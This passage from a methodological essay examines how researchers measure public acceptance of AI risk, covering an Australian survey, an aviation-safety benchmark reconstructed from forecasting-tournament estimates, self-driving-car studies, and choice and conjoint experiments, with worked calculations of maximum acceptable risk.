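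Of the 100 people who judged the jobs, 83 favoured an AI IT support specialist, 52 an AI lawyer and 38 an AI teacher. The researchers sorted the reasons into *cost-benefit* reasoning, which looks at outcomes, and *rule-based* reasoning, which treats an act as right or wrong in itself. Ana's counting of expected deaths is cost-benefit reasoning, and Ben's insistence on consent is partly rule-based. Cost-benefit reasoning appeared in 91% of answers about IT support. Rule-based reasoning was most common for the teacher (30%) and the lawyer (22%), the two least popular uses. Support was about 23 percentage points lower where people gave a rule-based reason, after the researchers adjusted for the other features of an answer.

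This could mean that rules lead people to reject AI, or equally that people who dislike a use of AI look for a principle to justify the feeling. Either way, it points to a weakness in the German design, which asked people why the risks do or don't outweigh the advantages. Someone who thinks that only humans should judge humans has to restate that belief as an unusually large risk. Mun and colleagues asked a more open question, so they could see both reasons based on rules and reasons based on weighing risks against advantages.

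The "if" sentences are the most useful part of their design for a developer because they turn an opinion into a requirement. In 53% of answers, the condition concerned how well the system works, such as how often it misses a diagnosis. Conditions also concerned how people use it (40%) and its effects on society (36%), such as lawyers losing their jobs. These figures are less certain than they look because a language model coded the answers. An earlier version of the paper, *Diverse Perspectives on AI* (2025), used o1-mini to code the same answers, while the published version used GPT-4o.

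| Share of answers that mention | o1-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, for the AI lawyer | 62% | 41% |
| Respect for authority, for the AI lawyer | 37% | 28% |
| A condition on how people use the AI | 32% | 40% |
| A condition on its effects on society | 42% | 36% |

The last two categories swapped places between the two versions, even though nobody's opinion had changed. The researchers had checked each model against 100 answers coded by people, and agreement ranged from moderate to almost perfect depending on the category. The shares of cost-benefit and rule-based reasoning are the same in both versions, so the main comparison seems more reliable than the finer categories.

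### Reasons as evidence

Kieslich and colleagues conclude that citizens can identify many risks and reason about complex trade-offs. Their quotations show that some people can, but not how common this is, and the researchers note that other answers repeated familiar claims that technology will fix everything. The study also didn't test whether respondents were right. One believed that AI takes more into account than a judge could, and another believed that it can't tell whether someone is lying. These statements show what the two respondents considered, but they aren't evidence about legal AI. Separate tests of legal research tools do support respondents' most common fear, that the AI makes mistakes.

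People's stated reasons may also not be their real ones. An early version of *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a preprint on opposition to four AI uses, reports that most opponents of legal AI disregarded its potential risks and benefits. The later version adds that most participants did not oppose AI, but that most of those who did would keep their view even if AI proved beneficial. If so, an opponent who complains about errors may still object after engineers fix them.

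Mun and colleagues provide only weak evidence of the opposite. Just 7% of their answers said that nothing would change the person's mind, but that figure includes supporters as well as opponents, and a sentence that ends in "if..." prompts people to supply a condition whether or not they have one. It would be better to ask first whether anything could change the person's mind, and then what.

### A model with no single use

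Julia's dispute involves one task and two people. A frontier model can draft her complaint, write software, advise a patient and help an attacker break into a hospital's computers. The company releases all of these abilities together, except those it manages to block, so people need to judge the whole release and its safeguards. Researchers would therefore need stories about common uses as well as rare, dangerous ones. *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (Eriksson, 2025) used a taxonomy of 100 AI applications with 587 Americans, so a study can cover this many uses, though few people would write out their reasons for all 100.

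Researchers can't simply average the ratings of separate stories. If someone gives nine everyday uses a 4 and the hospital attack a 1, the average is 3.7, which looks like approval. But she may still think the attack alone is reason enough to withhold the model. After reading the stories, respondents would have to judge all the uses together and say which safeguards would change their answer.

The stories would also have to include people who never chose to use the model. When the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025, 48.6% called AI very or extremely risky for society, but only 24.1% said the same about the risk to themselves. In the German ratings of 71 statements, personal and social risk rose and fell together almost perfectly, though one could still be much higher than the other. A story told from the user's point of view may therefore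 draw out less concern than one told from that of a patient in the hospital.

Probability is harder to put into a story. Julia's story has one ending, and a reader can't tell from it whether such disputes end well nine times in ten or 999 times in 1,000. For everyday errors, researchers could show several endings in realistic proportions. For a catastrophe with a chance of one in 10,000, they would need 9,999 stories without the catastrophe for each one with it. Showing only the catastrophe would make it seem likely, and leaving it out would hide the main reason for asking. Researchers would have to state the probability alongside the story and ask respondents whether it was low enough.

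## Asking how much AI risk is acceptable

Some researchers ask people directly how much AI risk they would accept, without presenting a story. They may compare AI with a familiar standard, such as the safety of air travel. They may also state a probability of disaster and ask whether people would accept it, or ask whether people would support a delay that cut the risk by a stated amount. A University of Queensland team used all three formats with 933 Australians in its Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence. The team compiled its technical report on 26 November 2025 (University of Queensland, *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap*, 2026). *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (Noetel, 2026) gives the main results.

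| Format | Gist of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar standard | Should AI be as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% expect AI to meet or exceed that standard |
| Stated probability | Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years? | Half would not |
| Delay for a cut in risk | Would you support a 10-year delay in advanced AI to reduce catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% would |

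Noetel summarises the questions without quoting them and doesn't say how the team defined "catastrophic", which could mean anything from thousands of deaths to the death of a tenth of humanity. Two respondents could both refuse a 1% risk but mean very different things, because they had different events in mind. Noetel also uses the article to argue for AI-specific regulation, which Australia's Productivity Commission had called a "last resort".

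### As safe as flying

Noetel puts the risk of death on a commercial flight at 1 in 30 million and total deaths at about 150 a year, so the 94% who support holding AI to the same standard appear to favor a very strict limit.

It's less clear what the 94% had in mind. Few people know the death rate per flight. Some may have thought of engineering rules, such as the American guidance that a failure able to bring down an airliner should have a probability below one in a billion per flight hour. Others may have thought of the whole system of testing, licensing and crash investigation, which involves no particular number. That last reading fits the survey's finding that nine in ten respondents said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits and incident reporting would increase their trust in AI.

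The question, at least as Noetel reports it, also mentions no tradeoff, so respondents can agree without giving anything up. To disagree, they have to say that it's acceptable for AI to be more dangerous than a plane. If the researchers had added that airline-grade safety would make AI tools ten times more expensive, or keep them off the market until 2060, some of the 94% would presumably have settled for less, though we can't tell how many. When the team did ask about a tradeoff, 72% still wanted the government to put managing risks ahead of driving innovation, so the preference for caution doesn't rest on the aviation question alone. But "innovation" is vague, and this second question doesn't specify a level of safety.

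The European Union's aviation safety agency treats public acceptance of AI as a condition in addition to technical safety, not a substitute for it. The agency prepared a survey for 2026 on whether people would accept AI in five uses, including automated drone landings and planes that taxi by themselves. Money.ro's *Putem avea încredere în zborurile de pasageri asistate de inteligența artificială?* reports that the results will not decide whether a system gets approval. A popular system would still have to pass every technical test. The agency also says it won't introduce a technically safe system without considering ethics and users' trust.

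### Where 4,000 and 30,000 come from

Noetel also claims that expert assessments put the risk from AI at least 4,000 times above the aviation standard, and that AI experts put it 30,000 times above. He doesn't show the calculation in the article, but both numbers can be reconstructed from a forecasting tournament.

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and brought together specialists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions. They estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe, meaning the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and the chance that it would cause extinction, meaning fewer than 5,000 survivors. Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse?* gives the median answers for the period to 2100. Assume that a catastrophe kills exactly a tenth of the world's 8 billion people and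 that extinction kills everyone, then spread the deaths over 75 years:

expected deaths per year = (chance of catastrophe × 0.1 + chance of extinction) × 8 billion ÷ 75

| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 2.1% | 12% |
| Chance of extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |
| Expected deaths per year | 629,000 | 4.48 million |
| Multiple of aviation's 150 deaths | 4,200 | 29,900 |

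Noetel's team probably used a similar formula, since this one reproduces both of his figures. It also fits his article's opening image of five Dreamliners crashing every day, since 629,000 deaths a year is about 1,700 a day, or five planes with roughly 340 people in each.

The formula double counts, because an extinction is also a catastrophe. The experts' 12% should already include their 3%, which leaves 9% for catastrophes that some people survive. Correcting this lowers the multiples only slightly, to about 3,900 and 27,700. Changing the assumed death toll has a larger effect and raises them. A catastrophe kills *more than* a tenth of humanity by definition, and if catastrophes with survivors killed 30% on average, the corrected multiples would be about 6,400 and 40,500.

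The forecasts are a weaker point. Noetel says the people behind the 2% to 12% range have proven track records in prediction tournaments. The superforecasters do, but the 12% comes from AI specialists, who took part because of their knowledge of the subject. The superforecasters' record covers only short time horizons, as *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* acknowledges, and nobody has a record of forecasting catastrophes 75 years ahead. Both groups also answered before ChatGPT's release.

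Averaging over 75 years is also a problem, because Noetel calls the result the risk that Australians "currently face", while the forecasters expected most of that risk to come later. The superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01%. If such a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, that would be 10,000 expected deaths a year from 2022 to 2030, or 67 times aviation's toll. If it killed everyone, it would be 667 times. The AI experts' estimate for 2030 was 35 times higher, at 0.35%, so on their view the present risk could be thousands of times aviation's.

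Newer estimates would help here. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), whose corresponding author is Noetel, 272 experts rated the probability and severity of 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* presents the experts' average probabilities of catastrophe for 2025 to 2030, a much better period for a claim about current risk.

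### Per flight, per year or per person

Noetel gives the aviation standard both as a 1 in 30 million risk to one passenger on one flight and as a worldwide total of 150 deaths. The two aren't interchangeable, because the total depends on how much people fly. At a risk of 1 in 30 million, 150 deaths correspond to 4.5 billion passenger journeys. The reconstruction compares totals, which is reasonable, but respondents didn't choose that comparison, and other comparisons give very different multiples.

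| What AI's expected deaths are compared with | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths in commercial aviation | 4,200 times higher | 29,900 times higher |
| The yearly risk to someone who takes ten flights a year | 240 times higher | 1,700 times higher |
| All deaths in road traffic, which kills over a million people a year | about half | about 4 times higher |

The second row is lower because the average person flies only about once every two years. The third shows how much the choice of benchmark matters. If researchers had asked whether AI should be at least as safe as road traffic, they might also have found large majorities in favour, and by the superforecasters' estimates AI would already meet that standard.

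A limit per use would also give a different result. If people used AI systems a billion times a day, one death per 30 million uses would allow about 33 deaths a day, or about 12,000 a year, which is 80 times aviation's total. Someone who wants each use of a chatbot to be as safe as a flight therefore accepts far more deaths than someone who wants AI as a whole to kill no more people than planes do.

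Two very different situations can also have the same number of expected deaths. Five plane crashes a day would cause certain, visible deaths, whereas the superforecasters' estimate implies about a 98% chance of no AI catastrophe this century and a small chance of an enormous one. Ana, who multiplies probabilities by deaths, would consider the two equally bad. Ben would probably consider the AI risk worse, because humanity could recover from plane crashes.

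Still, if respondents meant that the chance of extinction should count towards a total no higher than aviation's, no plausible correction would bring the estimated risk within their limit. At 150 deaths a year, the limit over 75 years is 11,250 deaths. A chance of extinction of about 1 in 700,000 would account for that many expected deaths by itself, and the superforecasters' estimate is 2,700 times higher. But it remains doubtful whether 94% of Australians hold a limit anything like 1 in 700,000.

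### A 1% chance of catastrophe

The survey's yes-or-no question suggests that many people who want AI to be as safe as flying would also accept a much higher risk. Half of the respondents refused a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and 20 more years of life. If the other half accepted, and the same people answered both questions, then at least 44% of the sample accepted the 1% risk despite being among the 94% who wanted AI to be as safe as flying (94% + 50% − 100%). With the tournament's minimum death toll, a 1% risk means 8 million expected deaths, about 700 times the aviation allowance for the whole period to 2100.

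These people's answers may be consistent. They may have thought of everyday products when they read about aviation and of something far more powerful when they read about climate change. They may also tolerate more risk for a larger benefit, as Starr believed people do. In either case, the aviation question did not measure the most risk they would accept. The multiple of 4,000 compares a forecast with a benchmark that people endorsed when offered no benefit, not with the limit of what they would tolerate.

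A question that states a probability has a clear advantage over one that names a standard, because respondents don't need to estimate the risk themselves. Ana would readily accept the risk. Twenty extra years for 8 billion people is 160 billion years of life. If each of 8 million expected victims lost 40 years, the loss would be 320 million years, so the benefit is 500 times larger even before she counts the benefit to the climate. She would hesitate only if "catastrophic" meant extinction and she counted the generations who would never be born. Some of the people who refused probably share Ben's view that nobody may run such a risk with other people's lives. Others may not have believed that AI would deliver the benefits, or may not want to live 20 years longer, and a bare "no" doesn't distinguish between these reasons.

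Researchers also learn very little about each person by asking about only one probability. Someone who refuses a 1% risk might accept 0.9% or no risk at all, and someone who accepts 1% might also accept 10%. Since the sample split evenly, the middle respondent's limit is somewhere near 1% for this very generous benefit. To find the rest of the distribution, researchers would have to ask about many probabilities, as they have for self-driving cars.

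### How much safer than a human driver?

Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), in *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*, surveyed 499 people in the Chinese city of Tianjin about traffic risks of different sizes. According to CleanTechnica's *Autonomous Cars* (2018), the scenarios concerned either human-driven or self-driving cars and gave the risk as deaths per kilometre or per head of population. For each scenario, people chose one of four answers: never accept, hard to accept, easy to accept or fully accept. They didn't have to name a multiple such as "five times safer". Different people judged different versions, so nobody could adjust an answer about one kind of car to match an answer about the other.

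The researchers then related the share of people who accept a risk to the logarithm of its size:

acceptance rate = a − b × log₁₀(risk)

Here *b* is the number of percentage points by which acceptance falls when the risk becomes ten times larger. With one such line for each kind of car, a researcher can pick an acceptance rate, read off the risk at which each line reaches it, and divide one risk by the other. Suppose acceptance falls by 20 points for each tenfold increase and is 13 points lower for self-driving cars at every level of risk. To be as acceptable as a human-driven car, a self-driving car would then have to be safer by a factor of

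10^(13 ÷ 20) ≈ 4.5

These inputs are invented, but the actual result was similar. People wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. If acceptance fell by only 10 points for each tenfold increase in risk, half as much as in the example, the same 13-point gap would produce a factor of 20. A weakness of the method is therefore that a large multiple can mean either that people demand much more safety or that they barely react to the size of the risk (*scope insensitivity*).

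In an interview, *Self-Driving Cars Can’t Eliminate All Accidents So How Safe is Safe Enough?*, the research team cautioned that a single survey was "not conclusive". Liu's later paper with Wang and Vincent, *Self-driving vehicles against human drivers*, supports the result. It reports four studies in China and South Korea, and people in both countries again wanted self-driving cars to be four to five times as safe as human-driven ones. When the researchers described a self-driving car and a human-driven car as equally safe, people still accepted less risk from the self-driving one. Lower trust, rather than stronger negative feelings, explained the difference. People may therefore be asking for a margin in case the stated safety figures are wrong, which complicates using the multiple as a safety target. Better evidence or an independent inspector could shrink that margin without making the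 car safer.

When people compare self-driving cars with human drivers, they may demand extra safety partly because they overrate their own driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Nees in which most people rated themselves as better drivers than average. Suppose Grace believes she is twice as safe as the average driver. A car twice as safe as average would seem to her no safer than driving herself, and one four times as safe as average would seem only twice as safe. The same review covers a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues, in which pedestrians and cyclists, who are at risk from other people's driving, viewed self-driving cars more favourably than regular drivers did.

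These studies are also hard to reconcile with the aviation result, since a self-driving car is an AI system. If every car in the world became five times safer, road traffic would still kill more than 200,000 people a year, over 1,300 times as many as commercial aviation. The samples come from different countries, but it seems unlikely that Australians differ from Chinese and Korean respondents by a factor of a thousand. More likely, people compare cars with other cars, and use planes as the benchmark when a researcher suggests them. A general-purpose AI model has no obvious equivalent of the human driver, so whoever writes the question largely chooses the benchmark.

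Demanding extra safety can lead to more deaths. In 2017 the policy researchers Kalra and Groves argued for considering a looser rule, letting self-driving cars onto the market once they were slightly safer than the average human driver. The earlier example was a country with 40,000 road deaths a year. If self-driving cars were already twice as safe as people and could replace every car there at once, they would prevent 20,000 deaths a year. Waiting ten years until they were five times as safe would therefore lead to 200,000 avoidable deaths. None of the respondents who wanted cars to be four to five times as safe had to weigh those deaths.

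### Waiting for a safer system

Questions about delay capture part of what people would have to give up for lower risk. In the Australian survey, respondents who wanted catastrophic risk to fall from 5% to 0.5% had to accept a ten-year wait for advanced AI, and 80% did. This is much better evidence that people would give something up than the 94% who endorsed aviation safety. Support fell when the delay grew to 50 years, so respondents did react to its length, but more than half would apparently still wait. Noetel doesn't say whether the longer delay came with the same cut in risk.

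The question states how long people would wait for advanced AI, but apparently not what benefits they would miss. Suppose a catastrophe would kill 800 million people. Cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points then saves 36 million lives on average. If advanced AI would prevent a million deaths a year through better medicine, a ten-year delay means 10 million more deaths, so Ana supports it. A 50-year delay means 50 million more, so she opposes it. If AI would prevent 5 million deaths a year, she opposes even the ten-year delay. A respondent who expects little good from AI thinks she is giving up almost nothing by waiting, so we learn little from her "yes" about how much she would sacrifice for safety. There may be many such people. In the Lowy Institute's poll of Australians, *Risks and benefits of artificial intelligence* (2026), 64% said the potential risks of AI to society outweigh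 the potential benefits, up from 52% in 2024.

Age matters too. A 60-year-old who supports a 50-year delay will probably never see the benefits of advanced AI, but the catastrophe she helps prevent might have happened in her lifetime. She may be sacrificing her own interests for her grandchildren, or she may not care much about the benefits.

Support for a delay also does not show that people would accept the 0.5% risk that remains. Ben thinks 5% and 0.5% are both far too high. He would vote for the delay because it is better than going ahead now, but he would vote against release when the ten years were over. A regulator who read the 80% as approval of a 0.5% limit would wrongly count Ben as approving it.

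The stated cut in risk seems to explain much of the support for a long delay. In early 2024 the same research group surveyed 1,141 Australians, using quotas to match the population on gender, age and state or territory. *80% of Australians think AI risk is a global priority* (Noetel, Saeri and Graham, 2024) reports that two-thirds would support a six-month pause in AI development to let regulators catch up. The 2025 survey proposed a delay 20 times as long and got more support. Opinion may have shifted between the surveys, but the 2024 question, as reported, didn't specify how much a pause would reduce risk, so respondents had to guess.

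The contrast is starker in a Resolve Political Monitor poll, where only 10% of Australians backed a pause in AI development and another 31% wanted it to slow down. VOV's *Người dân Australia gia tăng lo ngại về AI*, which reports the poll, mentions no promised reduction in risk either. Both results can be accurate. Someone may gladly wait ten years for a tenfold reduction in catastrophic risk and still oppose an actual pause, because she doubts that it would deliver the reduction or expects other countries to carry on regardless. Regulators can learn from the 80% figure how people value the trade-off they were offered, but not whether any real policy could offer it.

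Researchers could describe the tradeoff more fully by stating the lives, income or treatments that people would lose during a delay. They would also have to vary the risk and the loss separately, because even if 80% of respondents supported a single package, researchers wouldn't know which part of it those respondents cared about.

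## Choice experiments and the maximum acceptable risk

In a *choice experiment*, researchers vary the risks and benefits of several options separately and have people choose between them repeatedly. They infer from the choices how much risk people would accept for a given benefit, so nobody has to name a figure. The 1978 method asked for one (how many times safer should skiing be?), and a few extreme answers could dominate the average. Choices also avoid differences in how people use rating scales, because someone who must pick one of two proposals can't rate both highly. When Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, asked people in seven countries to rate proposals for regulating AI, Chinese respondents rated all of them higher than other respondents did, probably because of how they use such scales.

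### Building a choice task

Suppose researchers want to know how much risk of an AI catastrophe people would accept in return for better medicine. They first pick the *attributes*, the features on which the options differ, and then a few *levels* for each attribute. The example below is invented.

| Attribute | Levels |
|---|---|
| Chance that the AI system causes a disaster killing a million people within ten years | 0%, 1%, 2%, 4% |
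| Medical benefit | none, a cure for one common cancer, cures for most cancers |
| Wait before release | none, 5 years, 10 years |

A *profile* is one combination of levels. There are 4 × 3 × 3 = 36 profiles here, which make 630 different pairs. That is too many for one person to answer, so each respondent might see ten pairs. A computer can draw the levels at random, or the researchers can use an algorithm to select profiles in which the attributes vary almost independently, so that they can estimate the effects of risk and medicine separately.

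A respondent might then have to choose between two plans that each offer a cure for one cancer, one with a 1% risk and no wait, the other with no risk and a ten-year wait. It's a good idea to include a third option, "do not release the system". Without it, someone who finds both plans unacceptable still has to pick the less bad one, and the researchers may mistake her choice for consent.

Brauner (2026), in *From Prompts to Preferences*, describes free software for running such experiments. It allows at most six attributes (the rows of the table), each with two to four levels, because people tire quickly beyond that. He also warns that some respondents look at only one or two rows. If a respondent reads only the row about medicine, her choices will imply that no amount of risk bothers her.

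### From choices to a limit

To analyse the answers, researchers usually assume a *random-utility model*. The utility *U* of a plan, meaning how much a respondent wants it, has two parts:

U = V + ε

*V* depends on the attributes in the table. The random part, ε, covers everything else that affects the answer, such as inattention or a reason the researchers didn't think of. The respondent picks the plan with the higher *U*. Under a standard assumption about how ε varies, the probability that she picks plan A over plan B follows the *logit* formula:

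P(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(V_A − V_B))

The probability of choosing plan A is 50% if the two plans have the same *V*, and it approaches 100% as A's *V* rises above the other plan's. The researchers look for the weights on each attribute that make people's actual choices most likely.

Say they find that a cure for one cancer adds 0.8 to *V* and that each percentage point of risk takes away 0.4. Set the *V* of not releasing the system to 0. For a release without a wait,

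V = 0.8 − 0.4 × risk

| Added risk (percentage points) | V of releasing the system | Probability of choosing release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |
| 2 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | −0.4 | 40% |
| 4 | −0.8 | 31% |

The *maximum acceptable risk* is the added risk at which a respondent is indifferent between taking and refusing the benefit. Here that means 0.8 − 0.4 × risk = 0, so the answer is 2 percentage points. In general,

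maximum acceptable risk = utility of the benefit ÷ disutility of one unit of risk

The units of utility cancel in this division. If respondents had answered twice as carelessly, both weights would halve to 0.4 and 0.2, but the ratio would still be 2. *Method for Calculating the Simultaneous Maximum Acceptable Risk Threshold (SMART)* (Fairchild, Reed and Gonzalez, 2022) derives the same ratio for medical treatments, where American regulators increasingly ask for such figures.

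*A discrete choice experiment to explore patients’ willingness to risk disease relapse* concerns people with psoriatic arthritis who might stop their treatment. A rise in the risk of relapse from 30% to 50% reduced their utility by 0.4906 units, or 0.0245 per percentage point. Getting rid of "some" nausea increased it by 0.7997 units. Dividing 0.7997 by 0.0245 gives the maximum increase in relapse risk they would accept to be rid of that nausea, which is 32.6 percentage points.

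The same study puts the acceptable increase in relapse risk for reducing nausea from severe to "some" at 76.1 points. Added to a 30% risk of relapse, this gives an impossible 106%. The calculation extended a slope measured over 20 points almost four times as far. The patients evidently hated severe nausea, but 76.1 points is not usable as a limit on acceptable risk.

In an AI experiment, researchers would more likely extend the line in the other direction, to risks smaller than those tested. The lowest risk above zero in the invented table is 1%, while a regulator might care about one in 10,000. On a straight line, a risk of one in 10,000 lowers an option's value by only 0.004 units, so a benefit worth a two-hundredth as much as the cancer cure would be enough to justify it. People may feel that way, but the experiment would not have asked them about a risk that small.

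### When risk doesn't follow a straight line

The simple ratio works only if each added point of risk matters as much as the one before. It does for Ana, who counts expected deaths. Other people may barely notice a small risk and become alarmed as it grows, or they may care most about the move from no risk to some risk and less about each further point.

Fairchild and colleagues give hypothetical weights for all three patterns. In each, going from no risk to a 15% risk lowers utility by 7.5 units, but the loss builds up at a different pace as the risk rises. The acceptable risks below follow from these weights.

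| Each further point of risk hurts | Benefit worth 1.5 | Benefit worth 5 | Benefit worth 5, with two equal risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| as much as the last | 3% | 10% | 5% of each |
| more than the last | 6% | 11.9% | 8% of each |
| less than the last | 1.1% | 4.5% | 1.9% of each |

An analyst who drew a straight line through the preferences in the bottom row would report a limit of 10% for people whose actual limit is 4.5%. To check for this, researchers can estimate a separate weight for each level of risk or add a squared term to the model, as *Patient Benefit-Risk Tradeoffs for Radioactive Iodine-Refractory Differentiated Thyroid Cancer Treatments* does for the risk of severe high blood pressure.

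The last column matters for AI because one model can raise several risks at once, such as cyberattacks and biological attacks. Fairchild and colleagues point out that studies normally compute the limit for each risk as if the others stayed the same. People who would accept a 10% risk of one harm or a 10% risk of another wouldn't necessarily accept both together, because either risk alone would offset the whole benefit. In the top row, they would accept only 5% of each, or some other mix that offsets the same 5 units.

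### People who refuse to trade

Some people won't accept added risk for any benefit on offer, so the ratio has no meaning for them. *Quantifying Preferences for CAR‐T Compared to Standard of Care* found such people among patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. The researchers grouped patients by their pattern of choices. One group traded risks against benefits, while another mostly picked the treatment with the lowest risk of death.

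The researchers computed acceptable risks only for the patients who traded risk against benefit. These patients would accept up to an 8% risk of dying from the treatment for two more years without a relapse and with only minor limits on daily life, if the treatment carried no added risk of hospitalisation for severe side effects. Younger patients with a college degree were more likely to be in this group, while older patients without one were more likely to minimise the risk of death. The 8% figure therefore leaves out many of the most cautious patients.

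People who refuse any added risk can have a large effect on whether a majority accepts it. Suppose 60 of 100 people trade as in the cancer-cure example and the other 40 refuse any added risk. At a risk of 2 points, 30 of the 60 traders accept. Even at a risk very close to zero, only about 41 accept (69% of 60). No level of risk above zero has majority support, even though the traders' maximum acceptable risk is still 2 points.

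Ben would accept only a risk below one in a million. In an experiment whose smallest risk is 1%, he would turn down every risky plan, so his choices would be the same as those of someone who accepts no risk at all.

### Looking for each person's limit

Ten choices per person are usually too few to estimate an individual's limit, so researchers pool the answers. With the *threshold technique*, researchers instead estimate each person's limit separately. In *Acceptable risks of treatments to prevent rheumatoid arthritis among first-degree relatives*, close relatives of patients imagined having joint pain and a 60% chance of developing the disease within two years. A year of treatment would cut the chance to 20% but carry three risks at set starting levels.

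Each person said whether they would take the treatment. The researchers then raised or lowered one of the three risks, depending on the answer, and asked again until the person's answer changed. The level of risk at which it changed is that person's maximum acceptable risk, with the benefit and the other two risks held fixed. This gives a separate limit for each person, so a regulator could see how many people reach their limit at each level of risk. But the technique needs a new round of questions for each benefit, and respondents may take the starting level of risk as a hint about what is normal.

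Health economists use a similar method, the *standard gamble*, to measure how bad people consider an illness. A person chooses between living with the illness for certain and a gamble that brings either full health or immediate death. The researcher changes the probability of death until the person finds the two options equally good. If that happens at 2%, life with the illness has a utility of 0.98, on a scale from 0 for death to 1 for full health. The 2% is also the highest risk of death that the person would accept for a cure. The Australian question about a 1% risk of catastrophe resembled one step of a standard gamble, except that respondents weren't also asked about other risks, such as 0.1% or 10%.

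### What political scientists measure instead

Political scientists call their choice experiments *conjoint experiments*, and they seldom compute a maximum acceptable risk. They usually estimate the *average marginal component effect* (AMCE), which Jens Hainmueller, Daniel Hopkins and Teppei Yamamoto introduced in *Causal Inference in Conjoint Analysis* (2014). *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines the AMCE as the change in the probability that people choose a profile when one attribute switches from one level to another, averaged over all combinations of the other attributes. Because researchers randomise the attributes, they can estimate the AMCE by comparing simple averages, without a model of utility.

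An AMCE of +7 points for safety doesn't show that most people prefer safety. Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, show that the AMCE can be positive for a feature even when a majority prefers the alternative. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters who rank four candidates. The same rankings work for four possible rules on AI, which promote either safety or innovation and are written by either the government or technology firms.

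| Rank | Hana, Ivan and Jun | Kofi and Lena |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Innovation, government | Safety, firms |
| 2 | Safety, government | Safety, government |
| 3 | Innovation, firms | Innovation, firms |
| 4 | Safety, firms | Innovation, government |

Hana, Ivan and Jun prefer innovation to safety if the same body writes the rules, but they care more that the government writes them. Kofi and Lena care most about safety. If all five people compare every pair of proposals, each safety proposal meets the three other proposals once per person, so the two safety proposals make 30 appearances. They win 16 times (53%), while the innovation proposals win 14 times out of 30 (47%). The AMCE of safety is therefore about +7 percentage points, although three of the five people prefer innovation.

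The AMCE combines how many people prefer a feature with how much the feature matters to them. That makes sense for predicting an election, where a voter may overlook a candidate's weak points on issues she cares little about. In that setting, the AMCE equals a feature's average effect on a candidate's share of the vote. But a regulator can't use it to learn what share of the public puts safety first.

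### Seven countries choose between rules for AI

Lundgren and Tallberg ran their conjoint experiment in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels, at least 2,000 in each country. They used quotas to match the national populations on age, gender and education. Their proposals had three attributes with two levels each. The purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI", either government authorities or technology firms wrote the rules, and the rules applied at either the national or the international level. Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals, three for AI in the workplace, three for policing and three for warfare.

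Overall, people were 12.5 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal if its purpose was safety rather than innovation. They were 2.9 points less likely to choose it if technology firms rather than the government wrote the rules, and 2.9 points more likely if the rules were international. The safety effect was similar for the workplace (12.1 points), policing (11.8) and warfare (13.7). The other effects varied more by area. People had no clear preference between firms and government for workplace rules, but they favoured the government by 4.6 points for policing and 3.4 for warfare. Their preference for international rules was strongest for warfare, at 5.0 points.

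The countries differed far more than the areas did. Effects in the table are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks those that were not statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Country | Respondents | Safety, not innovation | Firms, not government | International, not national |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 2,029 | +22.2 | −5.2 | +3.4 |
| Germany | 2,010 | +21.0 | −5.7 | +4.2 |
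| United States | 2,012 | +16.8 | −2.8 | +0.4* |
| South Africa | 2,026 | +14.2 | +3.0* | +7.0 |
| Brazil | 2,066 | +9.3 | +2.6 | +4.6 |
| India | 2,060 | +3.0* | −1.6* | +5.4 |
| China | 2,036 | +1.3* | −10.5 | −4.0 |

The results for India are less certain than the sample size suggests. Few people with little schooling took part, so the weighting counts some respondents about 17 times to compensate. Without weights, the safety effects in both India and China become statistically significant.

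These numbers also understate how often respondents chose safety over innovation when they had to pick between the two. In about 43% of the comparisons, both proposals had the same purpose, so those comparisons can't show a preference between safety and innovation. Dividing 12.5 points by the remaining 57% gives a gap of about 22 points, which means a safety proposal beat an innovation proposal about 61% of the time. The same calculation gives 69% in the United Kingdom and 51% in China. These are shares of comparisons, so they don't show how many people prefer safety. Perhaps 61% of respondents always chose safety, or perhaps every respondent chose it about six times out of ten.

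Many respondents probably had no strong preference between the proposals. Respondents picked the proposal listed first 55.8% of the time and the second 44.2%, a gap almost as large as the effect of safety. This doesn't bias the results, because safety and innovation proposals came first equally often. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, though the results were much the same without them. When people rated the proposals on a seven-point scale, safety raised the rating by only 0.22 points, and even the less popular features averaged above the midpoint. Most respondents seem to have liked safety somewhat more without objecting to innovation.

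This experiment cannot measure a maximum acceptable risk because none of its three attributes is a numerical risk. The formula requires the disutility of one unit of risk, and "people's safety" has no units. The results do show that the choice between safety and innovation mattered about four times as much as the choice between government and firms. But a person who would accept a 1% chance of catastrophe and one who would accept only a one-in-a-million chance could answer all nine questions identically.

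The experiment also can't separate perceived risk from acceptable risk. Respondents who saw AI as a risk rather than an opportunity preferred safety more strongly, perhaps because they expected more harm, tolerated less of it, or both. The same ambiguity affects an exploratory comparison, in which the safety effect was 8.5 points smaller among people with high education, high income and professional or managerial jobs than among people with none of these.

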